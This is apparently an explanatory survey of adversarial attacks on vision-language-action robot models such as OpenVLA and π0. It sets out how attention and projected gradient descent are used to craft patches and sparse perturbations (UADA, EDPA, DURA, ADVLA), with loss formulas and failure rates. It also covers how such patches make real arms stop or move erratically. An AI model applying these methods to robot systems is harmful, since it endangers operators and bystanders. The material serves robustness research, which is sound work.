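# Adversarial patches and sparse perturbations that target attention in vision-language-action models

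## What is a vision-language-action model, and what is its attention?

A vision-language-action (VLA) model is a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. Given a picture of a tabletop and a sentence such as "put the bowl on the plate", it computes the robot hand's next small shift and turn, and whether the gripper should be open or closed. Developers usually start with a vision-language model, which has already learned from web data to connect pictures and text, and train it further on recorded robot demonstrations.

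Like other networks that process images, VLA models can fail when an attacker makes a carefully computed change to an image, even though a person would still easily recognise the scene. Two kinds of change recur in attacks on VLA models. An adversarial patch is a contiguous, visible region whose pixels the attacker has optimised to mislead the model. A sparse perturbation changes only a few small squares of the image, which may be scattered across it. In several attacks, the attacker uses the model's attention to decide which region to change or what the change should achieve. Attention is a set of weights that the model computes while turning an image into an action.

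Attacks on vision-language-action models usually target OpenVLA, an open model with 7 billion parameters trained on 970,000 robot demonstrations. *OpenVLA* (2024) introduced the model, and its developers released the code and weights. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) explains OpenVLA's architecture and training in detail, and also reports experiments on a real UR5 robot arm.

### One camera frame through OpenVLA

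OpenVLA takes one colour image of 224×224 pixels. The image divides into squares of 14×14 pixels, sixteen across and sixteen down, which makes 256 squares. Each square, as the model represents it, is one visual token. (Much of the literature calls the squares "patches", which is unfortunate, because an adversarial patch is something else entirely.)

Two pretrained vision encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP, then process the same squares separately. DINOv2 contributes low-level spatial detail and SigLIP contributes higher-level meaning. Each encoder produces a vector of numbers per square, and OpenVLA joins the two vectors end to end. A small network, the projector, maps each joined vector into the space in which the language model, Llama 2, represents its words. After that step the picture is simply a run of 256 tokens standing in front of the tokens of the instruction. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025),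 in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, write the whole pipeline as a chain of functions:

$$y = f_{\text{act}}\big(f_{\text{llm}}([\,f_{\text{prj}}(f_{\text{v}}(x)),\ \text{tok}(c)\,])\big)$$

Here $x$ is the image, $c$ the instruction, $f_{\text{v}}$ the pair of encoders, $f_{\text{prj}}$ the projector, $f_{\text{llm}}$ the language model, $f_{\text{act}}$ the last step that decodes an action, and $y$ the action.

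A language model outputs tokens from a fixed vocabulary, but a robot needs continuous numbers. OpenVLA therefore divides each action dimension into 256 equal bins between the 1st and 99th percentiles of the training data. The bin numbers replace the 256 least-used tokens in Llama's vocabulary. At each time step, the model outputs seven of these action tokens in sequence: three for position, three for orientation and one for the gripper. The bins also limit what an attacker can do. Even when a manipulated image misleads the model, each decoded value stays within the ordinary range of the training data, so any damage has to come from ordinary movements made at the wrong moment.

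The robot carries out the movement, the camera captures a new frame, and the computation starts again. *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025) notes that the input at each step is a single image with no history.

Two later models differ from OpenVLA in ways that matter to an attacker. *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kim, Finn and Liang, 2025) introduces OpenVLA-OFT, a retrained OpenVLA that outputs continuous numbers instead of bins. In the paper's LIBERO simulations, it predicts actions for eight time steps at once, and the robot executes all eight before the model processes another image. One corrupted frame can therefore determine eight movements, but the model never processes seven of every eight frames. The strongest version of OpenVLA-OFT also uses a second camera on the robot's wrist, which doubles the visual tokens to 512. *π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues,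 2024) introduces the model of the same name, which is built on a different vision-language model, PaliGemma, and uses two or three cameras depending on the robot. It uses flow matching to refine random noise into a sequence of 50 continuous actions in ten steps. With either model, a patch that appears in one camera's view may be absent from another's.

### The attention formula

Inside the encoders and inside the language model, information passes from token to token through attention. The standard form comes from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*:

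$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

The network multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices and so obtains a query, a key and a value for that token. The rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold these vectors. To update token $i$, the layer takes the dot product of its query with the key of every token $j$, divides by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the length of a key, and applies the softmax function. Written out for one pair of tokens, the weight is

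$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d_k})}$$

The weights in each row $i$ are positive and add up to 1. The new content of token $i$ is the average of all the value vectors, weighted by row $i$. The division keeps the scores from growing with $d_k$. Without it, nearly all the weight could go to a single token early in training, leaving the gradients badly scaled.

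Each layer repeats the attention computation several times in parallel with different learned matrices, and each repetition is called an attention head. *ROCKET* (2026) reports that OpenVLA's language model has 32 layers of 32 heads, so a single pass produces 1,024 separate tables of weights. The model therefore has no single attention map. To show where it attends, a researcher must choose a component, a layer and a head, or average over many of them, and different choices may give different pictures from the same frame.

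For attacks on VLA models, it matters most which component the attention belongs to. **Encoder attention** consists of the weights among visual tokens inside DINOv2 or SigLIP. In OpenVLA the instruction does not enter the encoders, so encoder attention for a given image is the same whether the robot is told to pick up the mug or close the drawer. It can mark regions that stand out visually, but it cannot single out the object the instruction names.

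**Text-to-vision attention** consists of the weights from instruction tokens to visual tokens inside the language model, and it depends on the instruction. It exists in OpenVLA because the visual tokens come before the instruction tokens. The language model applies a causal mask, which lets a token draw on itself and earlier tokens but not on later ones (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026). The word "mug" can therefore draw on the visual tokens, but not the reverse. For OpenVLA-OFT, Kim and colleagues removed this restriction by replacing the causal mask with attention in both directions.

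### From 256 weights to a heat map

Papers usually show attention maps as coloured overlays on the camera image. To build one, *ADVLA* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2025), a sparse attack on OpenVLA, takes 256 weights from one of the two encoders, one per visual token, and arranges them in a 16×16 grid in the same order as the image squares. Counting from zero, token 100 falls in row 6, column 4, which covers pixels 84 to 97 from the top and 56 to 69 from the left. Smooth (bicubic) interpolation then enlarges the grid to the size of the image.

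An attention heat map with 50,176 pixels is interpolated from only 256 weights, one per image token, which is why its contours look soft. If attention were spread evenly, each weight would be 1/256, or about 0.004. An attacker who wants a mask with sharp edges ranks the weights directly, then sets the highest 25 to 1 and the rest to 0. The resulting mask covers just under a tenth of the image.

For text-to-vision attention, each instruction token has a row of weights for every head and layer, and part of each row falls on other words. To map this attention, one keeps the 256 weights for visual tokens, combines the rows in some way, and lays the result out on the same grid. In either case, a large weight means that the square contributes a large share of a mixture inside the network. It takes an experiment to find out whether altering that square would change the robot's movement.

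### Where the change lies, and how strong it is

An adversarial patch completely replaces the pixels it covers, and it may have any colours. *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Koh and colleagues, 2025) gives the altered image as $(1-p)\odot v + p\odot\delta$, where $v$ is the clean image, $\delta$ is the patch, $p$ is a mask that equals 1 where the patch sits and 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication.

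A sparse perturbation instead adds to the existing pixel values, and the attacks discussed here keep the additions small. They usually do this with an L∞ budget, which is the largest change allowed to any single pixel value. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 4/255 allows a value of 120 to become anything from 116 to 124.

The percentage of the image that an attack changes can mislead if readers ignore amplitude, which is how much each pixel changes. For example, a 50×50 patch can usually replace its pixels with any values, while a perturbation of 25 selected visual tokens at 4/255 changes each pixel only slightly.

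| | 50×50 adversarial patch | 25 visual tokens at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Area | 2,500 pixels | 4,900 pixels |
| Share of a 224×224 image | 5.0% | 9.8% |
| Visual tokens it touches | 16 to 25, depending on alignment | 25 |
| Largest change to one colour value | 255 | 4 |
| Upper limit on total change, per colour channel | 637,500 | 19,600 |
| Shape | one block | free to scatter |

The sparse perturbation covers almost twice the area of the patch, but the patch allows over thirty times as much total change if the background is pure black or white. Over mid-grey, where a value can move by only about 128, the ratio falls to sixteen. The two attacks involve about the same number of visual tokens. Calling one attack "smaller" is therefore ambiguous unless the measure is specified.

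### How an attacker computes the change

The standard tool for budgeted perturbations is projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker defines a loss $L$, a number that grows as the model's output gets worse. For an attack on a robot, $L$ might measure how far the predicted action departs from the correct one, or how far the encoder's output departs from its output on the clean frame. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) gives the update:

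$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\text{sgn}(\nabla_x L)\big)$$

The sign of the gradient $\nabla_x L$ shows, for each colour value in the image, whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss. PGD ignores the gradient's size and moves each value by a fixed step $\alpha$ in the direction that increases the loss. The projection $\Pi$ then brings any value that has exceeded the budget back within it, and the loop repeats. With a step of 1/255 and a budget of 4/255, a value that moves in the same direction each time reaches its limit after four steps. To keep the perturbation sparse, the attacker multiplies the gradient by the mask, so only the selected squares change. Twenty-five squares contain 14,700 colour values, and each changes only slightly, but the attacker chooses the direction of every change to raise the same loss.

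The number of attack steps needed depends partly on the goal. A handful may be enough to break an undefended model, but showing that a model resists attack is much harder. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) notes that strong PGD attacks may need a ceiling of thousands of iterations to measure robustness accurately, so surviving a short attack is weak evidence that a defence works.

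An attacker can optimise a patch in a similar loop without the amplitude limit. The bigger difference is usually how often the loop has to run. With a PGD perturbation of the kind Zhang and colleagues use, the attacker computes a new perturbation for each frame. Lu and colleagues seek a universal patch, a fixed pattern that should work across frames, tasks and positions, by maximising the average damage over many images and random placements. The search takes more computation, but the attacker needs none afterwards while the robot runs.

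### What the attacker must know and reach

Computing gradients requires access to the model's parameters, and papers classify attacks by how much access they assume. A white-box attacker can read the whole model. UADA, an early patch attack on OpenVLA, is white-box because it needs the parameters of both the encoder and the language model. A gray-box attacker can read only part of the model. Zhang and colleagues assume access to the encoders and the projector but not the language model. The attack by Xu and colleagues also needs only encoder parameters, though they call it "model-agnostic" in their title. A black-box attacker can read none of the victim model's parameters. In the version that Lu and colleagues study, the attacker optimises a patch on a surrogate, a different model whose gradients are available, and relies on the patch also working on the victim.

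The attacker's access also determines which attention map they can compute. Text-to-vision attention arises in the language model, so an attacker restricted to the encoders can compute only the victim's encoder attention. Downloading the public versions of DINOv2 and SigLIP is not enough for this, because OpenVLA's developers trained all of its parameters on robot data, including the encoders, after finding in early tests that frozen encoders led to worse policies. The gray-box assumption is therefore somewhat stronger than it sounds, since the attacker must have the victim's own encoder or something very close to it. If a robot runs the released OpenVLA weights unchanged, though, an attacker can get white-box access by downloading them.

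An attacker can change the image digitally or physically. A digital attack alters pixel values between the camera and the model, so the attacker needs access to the robot's software. A physical attack puts an object in front of the camera. Xu and colleagues argue that faint pixel noise is often impractical in the physical world, where the attacker may be unable to edit pixels, while a patch can be printed as a sticker. The attacker has less control over a sticker, because its position, angle and lighting vary from frame to frame, so Lu and colleagues randomly shift, skew and rotate their patch during optimisation. A 4/255 perturbation that changes with every frame is still, for practical purposes, a digital attack.

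### Errors that feed back

A robot's mistake on one frame affects the frames that follow, whereas an image classifier's mistake on one picture has no effect on the next. If a manipulated frame sends the robot's hand two centimetres too far to the left, the next frame shows the hand in that wrong place, and the model has to predict the next movement from there. OpenVLA has no memory, but because the hand is out of place, every later frame still differs from the one that an undisturbed robot would have received.

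A robot can in principle recover from an error, but Black and colleagues explain that this can be hard for a model trained only on clean, high-quality demonstrations, which contain few mistakes to learn to correct. The OpenVLA versions that researchers usually attack in simulation learned from such data, because the developers removed every failed demonstration. Small errors accumulate even without an attacker. When Kim and colleagues had OpenVLA predict eight steps at once instead of one, success on long tasks rose from 53.7% to 86.5%, which they attribute partly to fewer compounding errors. An attack may therefore not need to fool the model on every frame, because the robot's later movements could compound an error introduced at the right moment.

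### LIBERO and its numbers

Researchers measure this by having the robot attempt whole tasks. Most use LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm handles household objects on command. *LIBERO* (2023) introduced it to study how robots carry knowledge from one task to the next, and security researchers later adopted it. They use four suites of ten tasks. The model usually gets 50 attempts at each task, or 500 per suite, and the simulator checks whether the robot has reached the goal. The success rate is the share of attempts that reach the goal, and the failure rate is the share that don't. *OpenVLA* and Kim and colleagues report the following rates without any attack.

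| Suite | What differs between its tasks | OpenVLA failure rate | OpenVLA-OFT failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | the layout of the same objects | 15.3% | 2.4% |
| Object | the object to pick up | 11.6% | 1.6% |
| Goal | what to do with the same objects | 20.8% | 2.1% |
| Long | many things at once, over long tasks | 46.3% | 5.5% |
| Average | | 23.5% | 2.9% |

The OpenVLA-OFT column is for the version with the wrist camera and readings of the robot's own position. OpenVLA uses a single fixed camera. Its developers trained a separate copy for each LIBERO suite, so an attack "on OpenVLA" there usually targets four related models.

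A failure rate under attack has to be compared with the failure rate without one. If OpenVLA fails 50% of the Long tasks with a patch in view, the patch has had almost no effect, because the model fails nearly as often without it. The same rate would be a severe effect for OpenVLA-OFT, which normally fails far less often. With 500 independent attempts and a true rate near 50%, the standard error is about 2.2 percentage points, so a gap of a point or two between rival attacks in one suite could easily be noise. The failure rate also treats all failures alike, so an arm that freezes above the table counts the same as one that sweeps the dishes off it.

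## How does an adversarial patch make a robot policy fail?

In *Adversarial Patch* (2017), Brown, Mané and colleagues printed a sticker to fool an image classifier. When they placed it on a table with a banana, the classifier labelled the scene a toaster with 99% confidence. They optimised the sticker over many images and random positions, sizes and rotations, so the same sticker could work in scenes the attacker had never seen.

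A classifier fails whenever it outputs the wrong label, but a robot policy can output a slightly wrong action and still complete its task. Wang, Han and colleagues (2024) note in *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* that neighbouring action bins in OpenVLA differ by only about 0.007. An attacker could push the model into the wrong bin at every step while the robot's hand still went almost exactly where it should. The attacker therefore needs a loss that reflects how far, or in which direction, the wrong action moves the arm. Wang and colleagues designed three such losses, all for white-box attacks.

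### Three definitions of a wrong movement

The Untargeted Action Discrepancy Attack (UADA) aims for the largest possible error. For each action dimension $i$, the attacker takes the correct value and finds which end of the permitted range lies further from it. That end is $y_{\text{adv}}^i$. The model's output for the dimension is a list of 256 probabilities $P_b^i$, one per bin, and simply picking the most probable bin gives no usable gradient. UADA therefore works with the probability-weighted average of all the bins, and the attacker minimises its distance from the far end:

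$$L_{\text{UADA}} = \sum_i \big(y_{\text{soft}}^i - y_{\text{adv}}^i\big)^2, \qquad y_{\text{soft}}^i = \sum_{b=1}^{256} P_b^i\,\frac{b}{256}$$

Suppose the correct bin is 100 and the model puts all its probability there. On a scale where bin 256 is 1, the average prediction is 0.39 and its squared distance from 1 is 0.37. If a patch shifts half of the probability to bin 256, the average rises to 0.70 and the squared distance falls to 0.09. Shifting the same probability to bin 101 would hardly change this loss, so minimising it favours large errors over harmless ones.

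The Untargeted Position-aware Attack (UPA) concerns only the three position numbers, which together form an arrow showing where the hand moves next. Writing $y$ for the correct arrow and $y'$ for the one the model predicts with the patch in view, the attacker minimises

$$L_{\text{UPA}} = \alpha\,\frac{y'\cdot y}{\|y'\|\,\|y\|} + \frac{\beta}{\|y'-y\|}$$

The first term is the cosine of the angle between the arrows, which is 1 when they point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The second term shrinks as the arrows move apart, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ weight the two terms. A patch that minimises this loss sends the hand the wrong way, far enough for the error to matter.

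In the Targeted Manipulation Attack (TMA), the attacker chooses the wrong action in advance. The loss is ordinary cross-entropy, which falls as the model gives more probability to the bin for that action. Wang and colleagues set the target to zero, so that a successful patch suppresses movement along or around the selected axis. They tried each of the seven action dimensions separately, then the three position dimensions together.

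UMA, the baseline, adapts a standard attack on classifiers. It lowers the probability of the correct action bin without controlling which other bins gain that probability.

### Near-total failure in simulation

Wang and colleagues optimised their patches on the version of OpenVLA for LIBERO's Long suite and then tested them on all four suites, so three of the four tests used a model that they had not used for optimisation. They fixed the patch's position in each suite so that it covered neither the robot nor the objects, and they randomly skewed and rotated the patch during optimisation.

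Xu and colleagues, whose own attack comes next, have since repeated some of these attacks. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (Wang, Xu and Li, 2026) also repeats some of them, with patches optimised on the Spatial suite only. The table gives OpenVLA's failure rates in per cent, averaged over the four suites. Without a patch the average is about 24%.

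| Attack | Wang and colleagues | Xu and colleagues | Wang, Xu and Li |
|---|---|---|---|
| UMA (baseline) | 99.5 | – | over 99 |
| UADA | 100 | 97.4 | 100 |
| UPA | 89.7 | 97.4 | 95 |
| TMA (position) | 100 | – | 100 |
| EDPA | – | 100 | over 99 |

Three teams found that OpenVLA has essentially no resistance to an optimised patch. The table also shows that the baseline, which doesn't use distances or directions, does as well as the robot-specific loss UADA and better than UPA, another robot-specific loss, in the original experiments. The failure rate can't distinguish between attacks when almost all of them reach its maximum.

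Wang and colleagues therefore also measured how far the predicted action deviates, as a percentage of the maximum possible deviation. On the first position axis, the deviation was 21.0% for UADA and 14.1% for the baseline, so UADA's was about 1.5 times as large.

The attacks differed more in a harder test, where Wang and colleagues made the patches using the general OpenVLA model and BridgeData V2, a collection of real-world robot recordings, and then tried them on the LIBERO models. They call this setup "Physical", although the tests still took place in the simulator. UADA on the three position axes again produced 100% failure in every suite, while the baseline produced 56.4% on the Object suite. UPA averaged 70.7%. On the Goal suite it caused fewer failures than the baseline (57.2% against 80.0%) even though its patches caused larger average deviations, so a bigger error per step evidently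 doesn't guarantee more failed tasks.

TMA gives some idea of which movements a robot can do without. With patches made in simulation, suppressing movement along any one of the position axes caused failure more than 99% of the time. Suppressing rotation around the x-axis caused failure 67.6% of the time overall, and only 37.4% on the Object suite. Wang and colleagues explain that many of the tasks don't need that rotation, so the robot can often complete them without it.

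### The trials on a real arm

There is less evidence from physical robots than from simulation. Wang and colleagues put a UADA patch in front of a Universal Robots UR10e arm with a gripper and one fixed over-the-shoulder webcam. They report an attack success rate above 43% across 100 trials of grasping, placing and manipulating objects, with erratic movements like those in the simulator.

They describe this result as evidence that the patch works without further adaptation, and it probably is. But they give no failure rate for the same arm and tasks without the patch, and real robots fail often enough that this omission matters. If the figure is based on all 100 trials, its standard error is about five percentage points. It seems safe to conclude that a physical patch can disrupt a real arm, and that the near-certain failure in LIBERO overstates how reliably it does so.

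### EDPA: corrupting the picture and ignoring the action

UADA depends on how OpenVLA turns actions into tokens. The gray-box Embedding Disruption Patch Attack (EDPA) by Xu and colleagues leaves actions out of its loss. It corrupts the visual tokens before they reach the language model, on the assumption that this will make the robot move incorrectly.

EDPA combines two losses, and the attacker maximises both. One separates the clean tokens from the patched ones. Let $p_i$ be the vector for visual token $i$ on the clean frame and $p_i'$ the vector for the same token once the patch is in view:

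$$L_{\text{patch}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(\cos(p_i,p_i')/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(\cos(p_i,p_j')/\tau)}$$

The fraction compares a clean token's similarity to its own patched counterpart with its similarity to every token in the patched image. The constant $\tau$ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the fraction. If each clean token clearly matches its counterpart, the fraction is near 1 and the loss is near 0. If each clean token resembles all 256 patched tokens equally, the fraction is 1/256 and the loss is about 5.5. To raise the loss further, the patch must make clean tokens match other tokens better than their own counterparts, so the encoder no longer correctly represents what is where in the scene.

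The other loss changes how the image relates to the instruction. With $w_j$ as the vector for instruction token $j$,

$$L_{\text{align}} = \frac{1}{NM}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\big|\cos(p_i,w_j)-\cos(p_i',w_j)\big|$$

If the square that shows the mug has a similarity of 0.3 to the word "mug" on the clean frame and 0.1 with the patch present, that pair contributes 0.2. A rise of the same size would count equally, because the loss rewards any change in the image-text similarities. (The first preprint prints these two formulas under each other's headings. The "patch contrastive loss" is the one with the logarithm.)

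Xu and colleagues gave the separation loss a weight of 0.8 and the image-text loss 0.2, and optimised a 50×50 patch for up to 50,000 steps. When they varied the weights, OpenVLA failed at every setting, including those that used only one of the losses. OpenVLA-OFT's failure rate changed little, while π0's rose as the separation loss gained weight. The attack on π0 seems to work mainly by disturbing the visual tokens, and the image-text loss hasn't been shown to be necessary on any of the three models.

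Neither loss includes attention weights, but the patch still changed where the model attended. Xu and colleagues placed an EDPA patch in the top-left corner of the frame and plotted OpenVLA's text-to-vision attention, averaged over heads, in the first and last layers. On clean frames, the instruction tokens attended to the arm and to prominent objects. With the patch present, much of that attention shifted to the corner. The plots cover only a small sample of words and don't show whether the shift causes the failure or only accompanies it, but they do suggest why later attackers targeted attention directly.

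### Do extra cameras help?

EDPA doesn't depend on the form of the action, so Xu and colleagues could also run it on OpenVLA-OFT and π0, which output continuous movements. Each cell gives the average failure rate over three runs, in per cent, first without a patch and then under EDPA.

| Suite | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 14.1 → 100 | 1.4 → 39.7 | 3.5 → 29.8 |
| Object | 12.0 → 100 | 2.0 → 52.3 | 2.3 → 39.5 |
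| Goal | 26.9 → 100 | 2.8 → 80.8 | 12.0 → 44.3 |
| Long | 48.1 → 100 | 4.9 → 86.4 | 40.8 → 70.7 |
| Average rise, in points | 74.7 | 62.0 | 31.4 |

Xu and colleagues suggest that the wrist camera's additional view may make OpenVLA-OFT and π0 more robust, but they acknowledge that the models differ in other ways. Isolating the effect of the cameras would require training the same model with one camera and with two.

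Xu and colleagues could not work out, in real time, how a single physical patch would look from both viewpoints, so they optimised a separate patch for each camera and pasted it into that camera's image. This means they attacked the wrist view as well. A real sticker on the table would drift in and out of the wrist camera's view as the arm moved, so the attack might be weaker than the tabulated results suggest.

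### Why the patches look like robot arms

An optimised patch begins as random noise, and neither UADA nor EDPA specifies an object for it to depict. Even so, Wang and colleagues noticed that some of their finished patches strikingly resembled the joints of a robot arm. Xu and colleagues found arm-like structure in all the patches they examined, whether from UADA, UPA or EDPA. This structure was clearer in the EDPA patches for OpenVLA and OpenVLA-OFT than in those for π0.

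The two teams offer slightly different explanations. Wang and colleagues attribute the failures to training on few kinds of robots and restricted camera positions, which gives the models a biased representation that a patch can exploit by imitating the robot's most prominent features. Xu and colleagues think the visual encoder has overfitted to the appearance of robot arms, because robot datasets are small by internet standards and the arm fills much of every frame in third-person footage. They add that π0's robot training included wrist-camera images from the start, whereas OpenVLA-OFT's included them only during fine-tuning, which would fit π0's lower failure rate and less arm-like patches.

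EDPA provides some support for the encoder explanation. Its gradient never passes through the language model or the action, so whatever draws the optimisation towards arm-like patterns must be in the encoders or the projection. But the explanations overlap, since narrow training data would also make an encoder overfit. Neither team ran an experiment that would settle the question, such as retraining an encoder on many different robots and checking whether the arm-like patterns disappear from the patches.

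People easily see shapes in noise, so a patch's resemblance to a robot is better measured inside the model than judged by eye. Wang, Xu and Li did this by collecting the encoder's features from clean frames, both for squares that show the robot and for squares that show the background. They then scored every token by which group it fit better. With a UADA patch in view, strongly robot-like features appeared where the patch was, while tokens elsewhere changed little. They call this a "phantom robot" and report a similar effect for UPA-RFAS, a later attack that also manipulates attention.

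The resemblance of UADA's patches to a robot suggests a plausible mechanism. OpenVLA has to locate its own hand from the camera image alone, so if the encoder represents a second robot in the corner of the frame, the model may compute a movement for a hand that isn't there. *VLA-Hijack* (2026) builds an attack on this idea, and its patches display joints, metallic textures and grippers. Their resemblance to a robot is weaker evidence for the mechanism than that of UADA's patches, because the attack deliberately targets the robot's visual identity.

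An experiment with patches in different places also fits this explanation. *When Alignment Fails* (Yan, Xie and colleagues, 2025) introduced VLA-Fool, a set of attacks on OpenVLA through the image, the instruction or both. The robot failed in about 75% of LIBERO episodes with a patch that imitated a small object in the scene, and in all of them with a patch attached to its arm. A patch on the arm disrupts the part of the image that shows where the hand is, but it may also just cover the gripper. Yan and colleagues report no result for a plain sticker in the same place, and they ran only five trials per task.

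### How much does the attacker need to know?

Most of these results assume an attacker who has access to the victim model's parameters. An earlier study, *Manipulation Facing Threats* (Cheng, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), tested four levels of attacker access on LLaRA, another open VLA model, and three of those levels on OpenVLA. The paper's labels for these levels don't quite match the usual ones, so the table describes the access instead. Failure rates are in per cent.

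| What the attacker has | LLaRA | OpenVLA |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 14.0 | 40.8 |
| Vision-language model from before robot training, ordinary images | 17.4 | 40.8 |
| The same model, plus robot images | 19.3 | 38.3 |
| The victim model, ordinary images | 20.5 | – |
| The victim model, plus robot images | 94.5 | 100 |

Only the last row shows serious damage. On LLaRA, an attacker with full access to the victim model's parameters but only ordinary images did barely better than one with neither model access nor robot images. Parameter access helped much only when combined with robot images. The OpenVLA results are noisy (on one task, the weakest attack lowered the failure rate from 55% to 5%), but they suggest the same pattern.

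Keeping the final model private isn't enough to make a developer safe. Cheng and colleagues' weakest attacker had no model trained on robots, but Xu and colleagues tried an intermediate case, in which the attacker has the public base model that the victim was fine-tuned from. EDPA patches made this way still raised OpenVLA's average failure rate by about 50 percentage points, OpenVLA-OFT's by 27 and π0's by 9. Not having the task data hindered the attacker even less. Patches made on the Spatial suite caused OpenVLA to fail every episode of the other three suites.

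### Patches that look like ordinary things

The patches described so far are garish, so a person tidying the workspace might well remove them. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses DURA to make patches that look like natural images and steer the robot towards a chosen action, such as standing still.

DURA makes its patch with a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise in small steps. The attacker starts with a harmless picture, converts it into the model's compressed representation and partly covers it with noise. The model then removes the noise over 200 steps. At each step, the attacker adjusts the image slightly to push the robot policy towards the target action, then blends in a little of the version the model would have produced without the attack. The denoising and blending keep the patch looking natural.

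With white-box access, the attacker uses a gradient to decide how to change the patch. Without it, the attacker tries 2,048 slightly different patches, observes the action the robot model outputs for each, and uses the results to estimate which change to make. The attack repeats this update 100 times by default, which takes roughly 205,000 queries per patch. That is feasible for someone with a copy of the system or unrestricted access to an interface, but it is hard to imagine someone doing it while standing beside a robot in a factory.

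White-box DURA made OpenVLA fail every episode in all four LIBERO suites. The black-box version produced an average failure rate of 86.0%, ranging from 68% on Goal to 100% on Spatial. The unoptimised starting picture alone raised the failure rate from 23.5% to 39.5%, so optimisation accounts for about 46 points of the black-box version's 62-point rise. Both versions reached a 100% failure rate on π0-FAST, a variant of π0. Xu and colleagues attacked π0 itself, but the π0-FAST result is evidence against reading π0's better results under EDPA as general resistance to patches.

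Han and colleagues also measured the share of steps on which the robot performed the attacker's target action, because a task can fail without the robot doing what the attacker wanted. When the target action was freezing, the share was 82.0% with white-box access and 67.3% with black-box access, compared with 25.0% without a patch, since a robot often pauses in normal work. The attacker therefore had substantial but incomplete control, less than the 100% failure rate alone would suggest.

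If a patch can look like an everyday picture and still defeat OpenVLA, as in DURA, then a patch doesn't have to look like a robot arm to a human to work. The encoder might still represent such a patch as a robot, and Wang, Xu and Li's feature measurement could test this.

Han and colleagues instructed a real Franka arm to place a slice of bread in a basket. The arm stopped when they put the printed patch in the camera's view, resumed when they removed it, and stopped again when they put it back. Repeating the change within one run makes coincidence unlikely, so the demonstration is cleaner in that respect than the UR10e trials. It shows that such control is possible on a physical robot, but not how often it would work, because they tested a single task and don't report the number of trials.

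## How does ADVLA choose which parts of an image to perturb?

ADVLA is a sparse attack that Zhang and colleagues published in November 2025. The attacker can use the attention inside OpenVLA's vision encoders to choose which squares of the camera image to change. Changes of at most 4/255, in fewer than a tenth of the visual tokens, make OpenVLA fail nearly every LIBERO task.

### One frame, step by step

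ADVLA is a gray-box attack in which the attacker has no access to the language model or the part that outputs actions. The attacker can only corrupt the model's representation of the scene and expect the robot to fail, without aiming for a particular wrong movement.

*Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* (Pang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) classifies ADVLA as a white-box attack rather than a gray-box one, and describes white-box attacks as needing the victim's parameters and action space. ADVLA does need the parameters, because it uses the victim's encoders, but it doesn't use the actions.

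The attacker first runs the clean frame $I$ through the encoders and the projector. The result, $F_{\text{clean}}$, holds the 256 visual tokens in the form that the language model receives. To measure how far a perturbed frame has moved from this reference, the attacker computes its features $F_t$ in the same way and then the loss

$$L = 1 - \frac{F_t^{\top}F_{\text{clean}}}{\|F_t\|\,\|F_{\text{clean}}\|+\epsilon}$$

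The fraction is the cosine similarity between the two sets of features, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If the features were just two numbers, (3, 4) on the clean frame and (4, 3) on the perturbed one, the cosine would be 24/25 and the loss 0.04. If the perturbation only doubled (3, 4) to (6, 8), the loss would be zero, because the cosine depends only on direction. The attacker tries to maximize the loss. EDPA, the patch attack by Xu and colleagues, also corrupts projected features, but it produces a reusable patch.

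The attack can't start from the clean image itself. There the perturbed and clean features are identical, so the loss is at its minimum, and at a minimum the gradient is zero apart from rounding errors and a trace left by $\epsilon$. PGD would have no useful direction to follow. The attacker therefore begins by adding random noise within the budget, which moves the features slightly away from the reference. From that point the gradient shows how to move them further. (The paper's text describes this noise as Gaussian, while its algorithm uses uniform noise.)

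Each iteration takes a PGD step of 1/255 to raise the loss. After a few iterations, OpenVLA receives the altered image and outputs an action. The robot moves, the camera captures a new frame, and the attacker starts again with a new reference and new noise.

### Three ways to use the attention map

Plain ADVLA perturbs the whole image without using attention. Zhang and colleagues add attention in three alternative ways. The paper doesn't specify which encoder, layer or head the attention map comes from.

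ADVLA-AW (attention-weighted) enlarges the map to the size of the image and multiplies the gradient by it, pixel by pixel:

$$G^{\text{AW}} = G \odot \tilde{A}$$

Here $G$ is the gradient and $\tilde{A}$ the enlarged attention map. The intention is to concentrate the perturbation where attention is high.

ADVLA-TKM (top-K masked) multiplies the gradient by a mask that selects the 10% of visual tokens with the most attention, so the update changes only the squares of the image that correspond to those tokens.

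ADVLA-TKL (top-K loss) applies the same kind of mask to the features instead of the gradient, so the loss measures only how far the selected tokens' features have moved. The attacker can still change any pixel, because the encoders mix information between squares and a pixel in a far corner can affect a selected token's features.

| Variant | What attention changes | Where the update can alter pixels |
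|---|---|---|
| Plain ADVLA | nothing | the whole image |
| ADVLA-AW | the size of each gradient value | the whole image |
| ADVLA-TKM | which gradient values remain | the selected squares |
| ADVLA-TKL | which tokens count in the loss | the whole image |

Therefore, only ADVLA-TKM produces a sparse perturbation. An attacker could combine it with ADVLA-TKL so that the loss uses the same squares that are perturbed, but the paper tests each variant separately and reports results for only one mask size.

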